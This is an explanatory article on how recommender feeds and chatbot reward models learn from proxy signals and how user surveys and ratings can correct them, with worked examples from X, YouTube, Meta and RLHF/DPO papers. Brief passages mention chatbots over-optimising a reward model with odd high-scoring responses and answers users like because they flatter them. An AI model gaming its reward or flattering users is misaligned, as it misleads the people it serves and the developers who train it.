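# Using direct user feedback to correct reward models and ranking signals

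## What ranking models and reward models learn from

A recommender system picks and orders the posts, videos or products a person sees on an online platform. A chatbot is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developer has trained it further to give answers people prefer. Neither system has direct access to what its users want, so engineers train both on a proxy signal, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Recommenders mostly use engagement, which is any action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching for a minute. For chatbots, much of the signal has come from paid annotators who read several answers to the same request and mark the better ones.

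Both proxies can misrepresent what users want, because people click on things they later wish they had skipped, and annotators judge answers to other people's questions. One remedy is to collect feedback directly from users through short surveys, ratings and reactions, and use it to correct the system. Where this correction can be applied depends on how each system uses its proxy to produce a feed or an answer.

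### From engagement to a feed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, published the ranking code of its "For You" feed in August 2026, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*, so outsiders can follow the steps with real numbers. The first step is candidate retrieval, in which fast software narrows everything on the platform to a shortlist for one user. X says the shortlist combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts from the rest of the platform. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, the shortlist has a few thousand posts, of which 35 reach the feed.

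For each post on the shortlist, a model trained on past behaviour makes about sixty separate predictions. Most are probabilities that the user will take a particular action, such as liking the post, replying to it, copying its link, following its author, pressing "not interested", muting the author or reporting the post. A few are amounts, such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

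The value formula then turns these predictions into one number:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,\hat{p}_k(u,i)$$

Here $\hat{p}_k(u,i)$ is the predicted chance that user $u$ takes action $k$ on item $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives that action. The feed shows the highest-scoring items first. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes such a weighted sum as the typical core of a ranking algorithm, though the full version often has hundreds more terms.

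X gives user actions very different weights. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists about 20 points for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Negative actions have negative weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, gives a weight of −43.2 for "not interested" in August. The table applies four of these weights to three posts from accounts the viewer follows, using invented probabilities for the actions.

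| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copy link (20) | Not interested (−43.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A musician's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.184 |
| A political provocation | 5% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.259 |
| A guide to bicycle repair | 12% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.267 |

The photo's score, for instance, is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.02 − 0.086. The repair guide ranks first, although the user is more than twice as likely to like the photo. Without the "not interested" term, the provocation would rank first with 0.605, ahead of the guide at 0.310 and the photo at 0.270. The term changes the order even though this user would press the "not interested" button less than once in a hundred views.

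JOPR explains that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. The claim that spread after the August release, that one report (weighted −234) cancels 468 likes, is therefore wrong. Rare actions need large weights, or their tiny probabilities would barely affect the score. After adding up the weighted predictions, X makes further adjustments, such as keeping only 62.5% of the score of a second post by the same author and multiplying the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75.

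Platforms learn the predictions from data but have to choose the weights, which are constants, themselves. They want weights that maximise retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or longer. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to find them. Experiments must be large and long, so a platform can try only a few combinations of weights. Estimates from ordinary usage data mix the effect of the feed with differences between the people using it.

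So X keeps changing the weights. Mick found that by early December 2026, X had changed the "not interested" weight from −43.2 to −55.72. In the example above, that change alone would lower the provocation's score to 0.159, level with the photo's. X had also raised the reply weight for original posts between people who follow each other, from 5 to 20 by JOPR's reading. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, called it a 15-fold boost and credited it with cutting "ragebait" by an order of magnitude, as 404 Media (2026) reported. These figures for the increase don't match, and Bier's claim about the effect comes from a post on X, not a published experiment. Still, the change illustrates how much a single weight can affect a feed when the action it applies to, here a reply, can express anger as well as interest.

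### From annotators' choices to a chatbot

A chatbot writes each response from scratch, so it has no shortlist to sort. Its developers use a reward model, which takes a request and any response the chatbot might produce and returns a numerical score. They then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, to make high-scoring responses more likely.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 requests, then trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Most of the project's requests came from customers trying out earlier models. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst for each of 33,000 requests. Ranking saves effort because an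 annotator reads each request once and produces many comparisons, with nine ranked responses giving 36 pairs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an earlier experiment that saved effort in the same way by having labellers pick the best of four responses.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers assume that each response has a hidden quality and that annotators tend to choose the one with more of it. The Bradley-Terry formula, which has the same form as the formulas behind chess ratings, makes this exact. For a request $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ is

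$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%.

Training looks for scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the response they preferred and $y_l$ for the one they rejected, the reward model minimises

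$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

the average being over all comparisons. If the model puts the winner one point ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it puts the winner one point behind, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every response's score would change nothing, so OpenAI had to choose a zero point, which it set at the average score of the example answers its contractors had written. For the same reason, one answer can win a comparison even when both are poor. A user's thumbs-up applies to a single response, with no rejected response to compare it with. Anyone building a user-feedback reward model, which is trained on ratings or reactions from the chatbot's own users, has to account for this difference.

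Once the reward model exists, the chatbot practises against it. It receives a request and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

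where $\pi$ is the chatbot in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drift. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averages $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over the chatbot's own responses, so it grows as the chatbot comes to favour responses that the starting model would rarely have written. The constant $\beta$ sets the price.

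The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited range of responses, and its scores are reliable only near that range. Without the penalty, training can find odd responses that get high scores they don't deserve. This is called over-optimisation, which means pushing a model so hard towards a proxy that the proxy rises while the real goal stalls or falls. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) usually set $\beta$ to 0.05, so a response lost one point of reward if its log-probability had risen by 20 since the start of training. With a much larger reward model, a lower $\beta$ of 0.0325 gave better results, which fits earlier findings that better reward models are harder to over-optimise.

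The method succeeded on the measure its developers chose, which was labellers' preferences. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they also preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. A separate group of labellers, who had supplied no training data, favoured InstructGPT about as strongly. But both groups were contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labellers reading a request may misjudge what its author meant. They also acknowledge that the method fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Even within that group, training labellers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data about 70% of the time.

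Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the best possible chatbot under the objective above is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Turned round, this gives the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels when one subtracts the rejected response from the preferred one, so the chatbot's own probabilities can take the place of the scores in the Bradley-Terry loss:

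$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Minimising its loss makes preferred responses more likely, relative to the starting model, than rejected ones. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

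### Asking users, and waiting for them to speak

Users can correct either system in several ways, which differ in what the question is about and who decides that it gets answered. An item-level survey asks about one item, usually of a random sample of users just after they saw it. Facebook and Instagram have asked "Is this post worth your time?", and YouTube asks for one to five stars. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using such surveys. According to JOPR, when X includes a survey in its feed, it goes in the twelfth slot.

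A user-level survey covers a session, a day, a week or the product as a whole. For example, Meta has surveyed Facebook and Instagram users on whether they encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Such surveys can reveal problems that detection software misses, since whether a message amounts to harassment often depends on the history between two people. But the answers don't identify specific items, so the platform can't tell from them which posts to move down.

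User controls are buttons and settings that change what the same user sees next, such as "not interested", mute, block and follow. They are always available on screen or in a menu, but most platforms at the workshop reported that, apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of users use them. Low use doesn't show that the others are content. According to an internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default.

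Volunteered feedback, finally, is a rating or reaction that users choose to give, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer or a dislike on a video. It is not always distinct from engagement. Cunningham and colleagues count a like on a social network as engagement, partly because other users can see it, which makes it a message to them as well. A thumbs-down that only the chatbot's developer sees doesn't send that message. Users also volunteer some reactions far more often than others. A 2022 analysis found that people on Facebook used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

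The most important difference is whether the platform asks a random sample of users or waits for volunteers. Suppose a million people watch a video and 60% of them are glad they did. If 1% of the glad viewers press thumbs-up and 5% of the others press thumbs-down, the platform receives 6,000 thumbs-up and 20,000 thumbs-down, which makes it look as if only 23% of viewers liked the video. With ten million viewers, the figure would still be 23%. A survey of just 1,000 randomly chosen viewers, if all of them answered, would usually land within three points of the true 60%.

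Real surveys fall short of that ideal because many people ignore the question. If they differ from the people who answer, the results are skewed, which is called non-response bias. Volunteered feedback has the same problem, but with a survey the platform knows whom it asked and can compare those who answered with those who did not. The platform also chooses whom to ask, so a group that wants to sink a post can report it at any time but cannot arrange for its members to receive the survey.

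### YouTube's path from clicks to satisfaction

YouTube has passed through most of these signals. When it began building its recommender in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity on one "Trending" page, Cristos Goodrow, its vice-president of engineering, recalled in a 2021 post for YouTube. By early 2011, when Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations, the aim was to increase views, and his team used machine learning to maximise clicks. The numbers soared, Business Insider reported, until the team studied what users were doing. Goodrow gives the example of a viewer looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who clicks through one video after another of people talking about the match in their bedrooms, each of which counted as a success.

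In March 2012 YouTube began favouring watch time when suggesting videos, and it soon announced the same change for search. Views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube explained the switch to video creators by citing thumbnails that drew clicks to videos viewers then abandoned. It also stated its assumption about watch time that year: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier." It added that more watching meant more revenue for its partners.

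As evidence, the company reported that watch time rose immediately. This is weak support, since a system built to raise watch time should raise it whether or not viewers are happier. Goodrow's later report that more users kept coming back, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is stronger evidence because the system was not built to maximise retention. Some creators had begun to shorten their videos so that a larger share of viewers would reach the end, while others had begun to lengthen them to try to gain more watch time. YouTube told both groups that this would not work.

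Watch time also didn't measure how much viewers liked a video. Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, noticed this after watching a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace that he thought particularly good. "There's nothing really in our data about how much I like this," he told a reporter, in a story that Arab News carried in late 2017. By then YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version of the survey asked people to rate a video from the past week on a five-step scale from "one of the worst" to "one of the best". The answers had fed into recommendations since January 2017, and YouTube gave less emphasis to thumbs up and down, which people use with varying intent.

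YouTube used its surveys to create a new metric, valued watch time, which counts only the minutes viewers spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five. Most viewings get no rating, so YouTube trains a model on the survey responses to predict how any user would have rated any video. YouTube keeps some responses out of the training data to check the predictions.

YouTube added surveys to its older signals. It still looks first at whether people choose a video, ignore it or click "not interested", and at how long they watch, then uses likes and survey results to judge whether they enjoyed it. Viewers can also be satisfied with an inaccurate video. YouTube's executives conceded in 2017 that if someone rates a film about a faked moon landing among the week's best, the system will recommend it more widely. The survey correctly measures what that viewer wanted. YouTube treated accuracy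 as a separate aim and pursued it by other means, such as giving well-known news organisations more prominence.

Three things matter for any signal, in a feed or in a chatbot: how well it tracks what users want, how many responses it yields, and how easily people, or the model in training, can game it. Every viewer who opens a video produces a click, but a misleading thumbnail can attract clicks too. A star rating is a much better measure of whether the video was worth watching, but only a small share of viewings produce one. Creators were adjusting the length of their videos within months of the switch to watch time.

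## How far engagement and preference labels miss what users say they want

To measure the gap between engagement and what users say they want, researchers need both signals for the same people and posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected both on Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

### What Twitter users said about their own timelines

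The researchers recruited 806 people through a paid online piecework platform. All were adults in the United States who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that hid the Twitter page while copying the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. This chronological timeline is a useful baseline because it reflects the user's choice of whom to follow but not Twitter's ranking.

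Participants then saw all of these tweets shuffled together. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter (yes, no or indifferent). If they considered a tweet political, they also rated its leaning, said whether it attacked the other side, and reported how it made them feel about each side.

The table shows how the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings in the chronological timeline varied.

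| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Political tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Political tweet attacks the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

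Users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall but wanted the ranked political tweets slightly less. If the answers followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.18 would mean that a political tweet from the chronological timeline scored higher than one from the ranked timeline about 55% of the time. The difference in anger was much larger, reaching 0.75 for the anger expressed in political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline kept people on the site longer, so it did better on the company's main measure of success even though users wanted its political tweets less.

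One of the researchers' five preregistered hypotheses failed. They expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms choose rankings partly by whether users come back. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline. They gave each tweet 1 point for a yes, 0 for indifference and −1 for a no, then kept each user's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this timeline had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and less partisan content. Unfortunately, almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents, and almost all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common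 as in Twitter's ranking.

An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and co-authors found the reverse for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference showed people less of their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly a considered preference that people would keep even when asked to reflect. They also made a small change to their method, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which sharply reduced hostility without tilting the timeline further towards the reader's own side.

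Nobody used the third timeline. It drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had picked. A platform could choose from far more, including civil posts by political opponents. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

### Values on X and popular posts on Facebook

A later study of X found a similar gap using a broader measure of what users want. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users said they held in autumn 2024, such as caring, tradition and the security of society, with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed, as labelled by a language model. The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses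 the other.

Users' values correlated at 0.30 with the values common in posts from the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the ranking promoted. The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, whose correlation with the promoted values was −0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

Posts that users liked or reposted matched their stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but posts they replied to did not (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans). Yet the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people reply to posts they object to and the ranking then shows them more such posts. They have not tested this experimentally, and their data on individual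 engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

Facebook found a related problem by asking users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported from internal documents, in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, that users were more likely to rate a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the pattern was strongest in the top 1 to 2% of posts by reach.

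Facebook's engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and ranked those posts lower. Users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. Facebook then tested and adopted a version that demoted more posts, but each by less. This version left more objectionable content in place than the first but did not reduce visits.

The Facebook survey asked a different question from the Twitter study. Someone can enjoy a post and still think it does harm, and workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get significantly different answers. So the survey shows that wide reach conflicts with users' judgment of what is good for the world, but it is weaker evidence that users themselves did not want to see the posts.

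### Whether judges of chatbots agree with the people who asked

With chatbots, the gap is between the person who wrote a request and whoever judges the response. Few studies compare the two directly. Many evaluations assume that an outsider can infer a user's experience from a transcript, an assumption that *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) describes as largely untested.

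Results from a related task, labelling emotions in text, are discouraging. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people said they had expressed in their own posts with the labels other people and language models gave those posts. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the closest test of reward models against users. Its 87 participants judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, one of three chatbots wrote two answers, one using notes about the participant and one without them. The researchers checked whether automatic judges could pick the participant's favourite in the 291 pairs where the preference was strong.

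The two models mostly could not identify which answer participants preferred. Skywork-Reward-V2, a publicly available reward model, picked the preferred answer 53% of the time when it had the notes and 59% when it did not. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, did so 58% of the time. Always choosing the answer written without notes would have scored 55%. Both models chose the personalised answer more often than participants did (81% of pairs for Skywork and 67% for GPT-5.2, compared with 45% for participants).

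Perfect accuracy is impossible here because people's choices are not fully consistent. When ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time, or 74% where their first preference had been strong. But a small model trained on other participants' choices reached 73% accuracy, so the standard judges were missing something that could be learned from those choices. These comparisons were a hard case because the researchers selected pairs in which the notes had changed the answer substantially.

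Judges did better at predicting ordinary likes and dislikes. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models on 2,000 responses from a Chinese AI assistant, half with positive user feedback and half with negative. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75% of the time. It recognised 89% of the responses users had liked but only 62% of those they had disliked. Every other model was also better at recognising liked responses, and DeepSeek V3 identified only 12% of the disliked ones.

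Detailed scoring criteria, which developers often give to annotators and automatic judges, made the models miss more failures. With the criteria, three of the strongest models recognised only 20 to 42% of the failures. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models tend to check for factual errors, whereas many of the complaints were about long-windedness or insensitivity. A model they trained on about 17,000 examples of user feedback caught 72% of the failures.

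Judges make mistakes partly because they know too little about the user. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, no model scored above 76% in any subject area, and larger models were not reliably better. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, having judges infer what kind of person was asking before they scored the response raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average.

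Human annotators can also misjudge what users want. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators guessed which of two conversations a user would find more satisfying. Excluding ties, they agreed with each other 65% of the time. Even high agreement would not show that they were right, since annotators who share a set of guidelines can agree with each other and still misjudge the user. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers therefore measures only how consistent they were with each other.

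Annotators are sometimes meant to disagree with users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that expert annotators at Meta may not share the priorities of everyday users. They trained a model to predict which responses would get a heart reaction, and found that it tended to score responses higher when annotator-based scores rated them more helpful, but lower when those scores rated them safer. One reason is that users rarely reward a refusal, even an appropriate one. Replacing the annotators' safety judgments with user reactions would therefore teach the chatbot to refuse too rarely.

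### How more engagement can mean less welfare

When what people do conflicts with what they say they want, a platform has to decide which to rely on. Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preference (inferring what people want from what they choose) over stated preference (asking them). In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how revealed preference can mislead even a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare.

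They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who looks at one item after another and has two sets of preferences, one reflective and one impulsive. The reflective side gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item until its interest runs out, and after each item its interest continues with probability $q$. Looking at an item also means giving up $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the impulsive side makes the user look at the next one with probability $p$, which they call "moreishness", whether or not the reflective side wants to stop.

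A session therefore has two parts. The user first looks at an average of $1/(1-q)$ items with real interest, gaining $\bar v-W$ from each. Then come an average of $p/(1-p)$ further items that the user views only on impulse, losing $W$ each time. The expected welfare $S$ and session length $T$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

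If the first expression is negative, the user stays away, so session length and welfare are both zero. Moreishness increases session length but reduces welfare. The table shows the results for $\bar v=3$ and $W=1$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
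| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Too hard to stop | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes raise the session from five items to nine. One nearly doubles the user's welfare and the other cuts it by 40%, but a platform that records only session length can't tell them apart. If the platform keeps increasing the content's moreishness, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing that changes, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

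Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that $\bar v=3+p$, while $q$ stays at 0.8. Engagement and welfare then rise together until $p$ is about 0.55, where welfare peaks. Beyond that point engagement is a bad guide to welfare, because it keeps rising until $p$ is about 0.94, where welfare has fallen to zero.

Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching when a single short one would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in their model, the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users only if it is more moreish, or if it holds interest for longer while offering less value per item. Where little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly the best a platform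 can do for its users.

The model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones and that this side decides whether to open the app, although people may also open it on impulse.

### The case for believing behaviour

Watching a video takes time that a user could have spent on something else, whereas answering a survey takes almost no effort. Economists call such statements cheap talk. The same applies when ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that these users have no incentive or obligation to judge consistently, and that it is hard to separate careful answers from careless ones.

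People may also give answers that make them look good (social desirability bias) or describe the person they would like to be. Someone who asks for more documentaries and less celebrity gossip may leave the platform if it shows them that mix.

Long experiments give this argument some support. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users assigned to chronological feeds spent less time on the platform and were less likely to return, and that the effect lasted for months or years. In Twitter's experiment, which began in 2016, users with chronological feeds saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A momentary impulse does not easily explain a difference that lasts for years, though habit might. But engagement does not account for the whole difference, because the feeds that did better also used measures of quality.

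The measured effect of a ranking change can also depend on how long a platform waits. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. A three-week experiment would have led YouTube to reject the change.

People also seem to mean what they say. The values that users reported to Epstein and colleagues matched the accounts they followed and the posts they reposted, although follows and reposts are public, so the wish to look good may shape them too. The Twitter study offers a better test, because participants who only wanted to appear fair-minded would hardly have chosen a timeline with fewer posts from their opponents and just as many attacks on those opponents. Social desirability may still have played a part, since people may have felt they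 shouldn't want angry political tweets, but it can't be the whole explanation.

### What each signal can show

Engagement data shows what users react to now, and there is enough of it to rank every post for every user. Retention adds evidence that people find the product worth returning to. But in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users return whether their welfare is 1 or 18, so retention is weak evidence of how much they benefit.

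Surveys are far too sparse to replace engagement data or preference labels, but they can show where engagement is misleading. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching. A platform could also ask how long people had wanted to stay. In the example above, users who wanted five items and viewed nine would have viewed four unwanted ones. Reducing that number to zero would be a poor goal, because it is also zero for users who never visit.

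For chatbots, a user's choice between two answers is the most direct evidence of which one they preferred, but the reasons may be superficial. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the strongest predictors of users' choices were more headings and greater length, ahead of the relevance of the notes about the user. People may also like an answer because it flatters them. Ratings depend on how the developer asks for them. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), users were much more lenient when scoring a chatbot than when discussing it in an interview, and their scores were only weakly related to what they said. Annotators' labels are better suited to standards that users have little reason to enforce, such as refusing a dangerous request.

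Satisfaction is also poor evidence that a chatbot has done what it was asked. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel of three people rated 40 conversations between AI agents and simulated users as satisfactory. An automatic check found that the agent had failed its task in 23 of them, a failure rate close to that for all conversations. When a task has a checkable result, such as a booking or a refund, developers have to check it separately.

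## Writing and testing the question

When a platform ranks a feed by predicted survey answers, the wording of the question determines what the feed optimizes for. Someone might enjoy a video of a street fight but consider it a waste of time. A ranking trained on answers to "Did you like this?" would show that person more fights, while one trained on answers to "Was this worth your time?" would show fewer.

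### Three questions about the same feed

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of question matters. The researchers, all at Meta, compared three questions about recommended videos on a large social media platform. They asked each question separately but under the same conditions, in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The return question, about how likely users were to come back to the platform "to view more posts like this", received 63,708 answers. The interest question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", received 58,872, and the worth-your-time question, "Was this video worth your time?", received 76,263. Each question had five possible answers.

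The team had first tried the return question on eight people in the United States, half of them infrequent users, who thought aloud for about half an hour. Interviewers asked what the question meant to them, which content they had in mind, how they chose a rating and whether the options made choosing easy. Respondents can go wrong at any of these points, for example by rating the whole feed instead of the last video. Seven of the eight could consistently tell the return question from the other two. Interviews like these can catch a misreading with little effort, but eight people can't show how common it is, and all eight lived in just one of the 18 countries. For the other languages, Meta had its translations translated back and compared.

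The survey appeared over the feed right after a video, with a thumbnail that users could replay. Meta showed it at random, regardless of whether the user had watched, liked or skipped the video, and later weighted the answers to account for people who had ignored the survey.

Unlike Meta, the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou surveys people only after they have watched seven seconds or half of a video. Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that this is meant to ensure the answer reflects a real viewing. However, the survey misses the videos people reject fastest. If 600 of 1,000 viewers skip a video at once and only 10% of them would call themselves satisfied, against 80% of those who stay, true satisfaction is 38%. Kuaishou's rule would measure 80%. A ranking model has to score videos that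 users would skip as well as those they would watch, so Meta's rule suits it better, even though an opinion based on one second of video isn't worth much.

### Related answers, but not identical ones

Two standard checks apply to any new survey question. Its answers should correlate with answers to questions about related things (convergent validity), but still differ from them where those things differ (discriminant validity).

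Bakhshi and colleagues averaged each user's answers to each question within a topic, then correlated the averages between questions. The return question correlated at 0.63 with worth-your-time (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.65) and at 0.58 with interest (0.56 to 0.60). The researchers would have considered the questions redundant at 0.85. Averaging removes some of the noise in single answers, so answers about a single video would probably correlate less strongly. A 2025 preprint of *Retentive Relevance* gave the same correlations with intervals of 0.71 to 0.75 and 0.66 to 0.70. Those intervals must be wrong because they don't contain the correlations, so the ones above should be used.

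The correlations also varied by topic. For videos about motivation, learning and do-it-yourself, the return question correlated more strongly with worth-your-time (0.69) than with interest (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with interest (0.65) than with worth-your-time (0.51). People seem to return to some topics because the videos are useful and to others because the subject appeals to them, so a feed trained on the return question would favour useful repair videos, but would favour appealing celebrity videos whether or not they were useful.

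Meta and Kuaishou then compared survey answers with engagement, but treated opposite results as evidence of a good question. Bakhshi and colleagues favoured the return question because its answers had little in common with likes, comments and other engagement, which they took to mean that the answers contained new information. Li and colleagues favoured their question because users engaged less than usual with videos they called unsatisfying and more than usual with videos they called satisfying. Neither result is enough to validate a question, because random answers would also be unrelated to engagement, and answers that matched engagement perfectly would make the survey pointless. To tell new information from noise, a team needs to compare the answers with something other than engagement.

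### Predicting who comes back

For Meta, the third thing was whether users returned the next day. The researchers trained a model to predict this from 28 days of past activity, the same day's activity, the user's interactions with the content, and basic facts about the user and the video. They counted users as returning only if they viewed more videos than the least active 5% of active users. They then added the answer to one survey question to the model's inputs and measured how much its predictions improved.

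The table shows accuracy and AUC. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen returning user higher than a randomly chosen user who does not return. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Information used | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
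| Plus return answer | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
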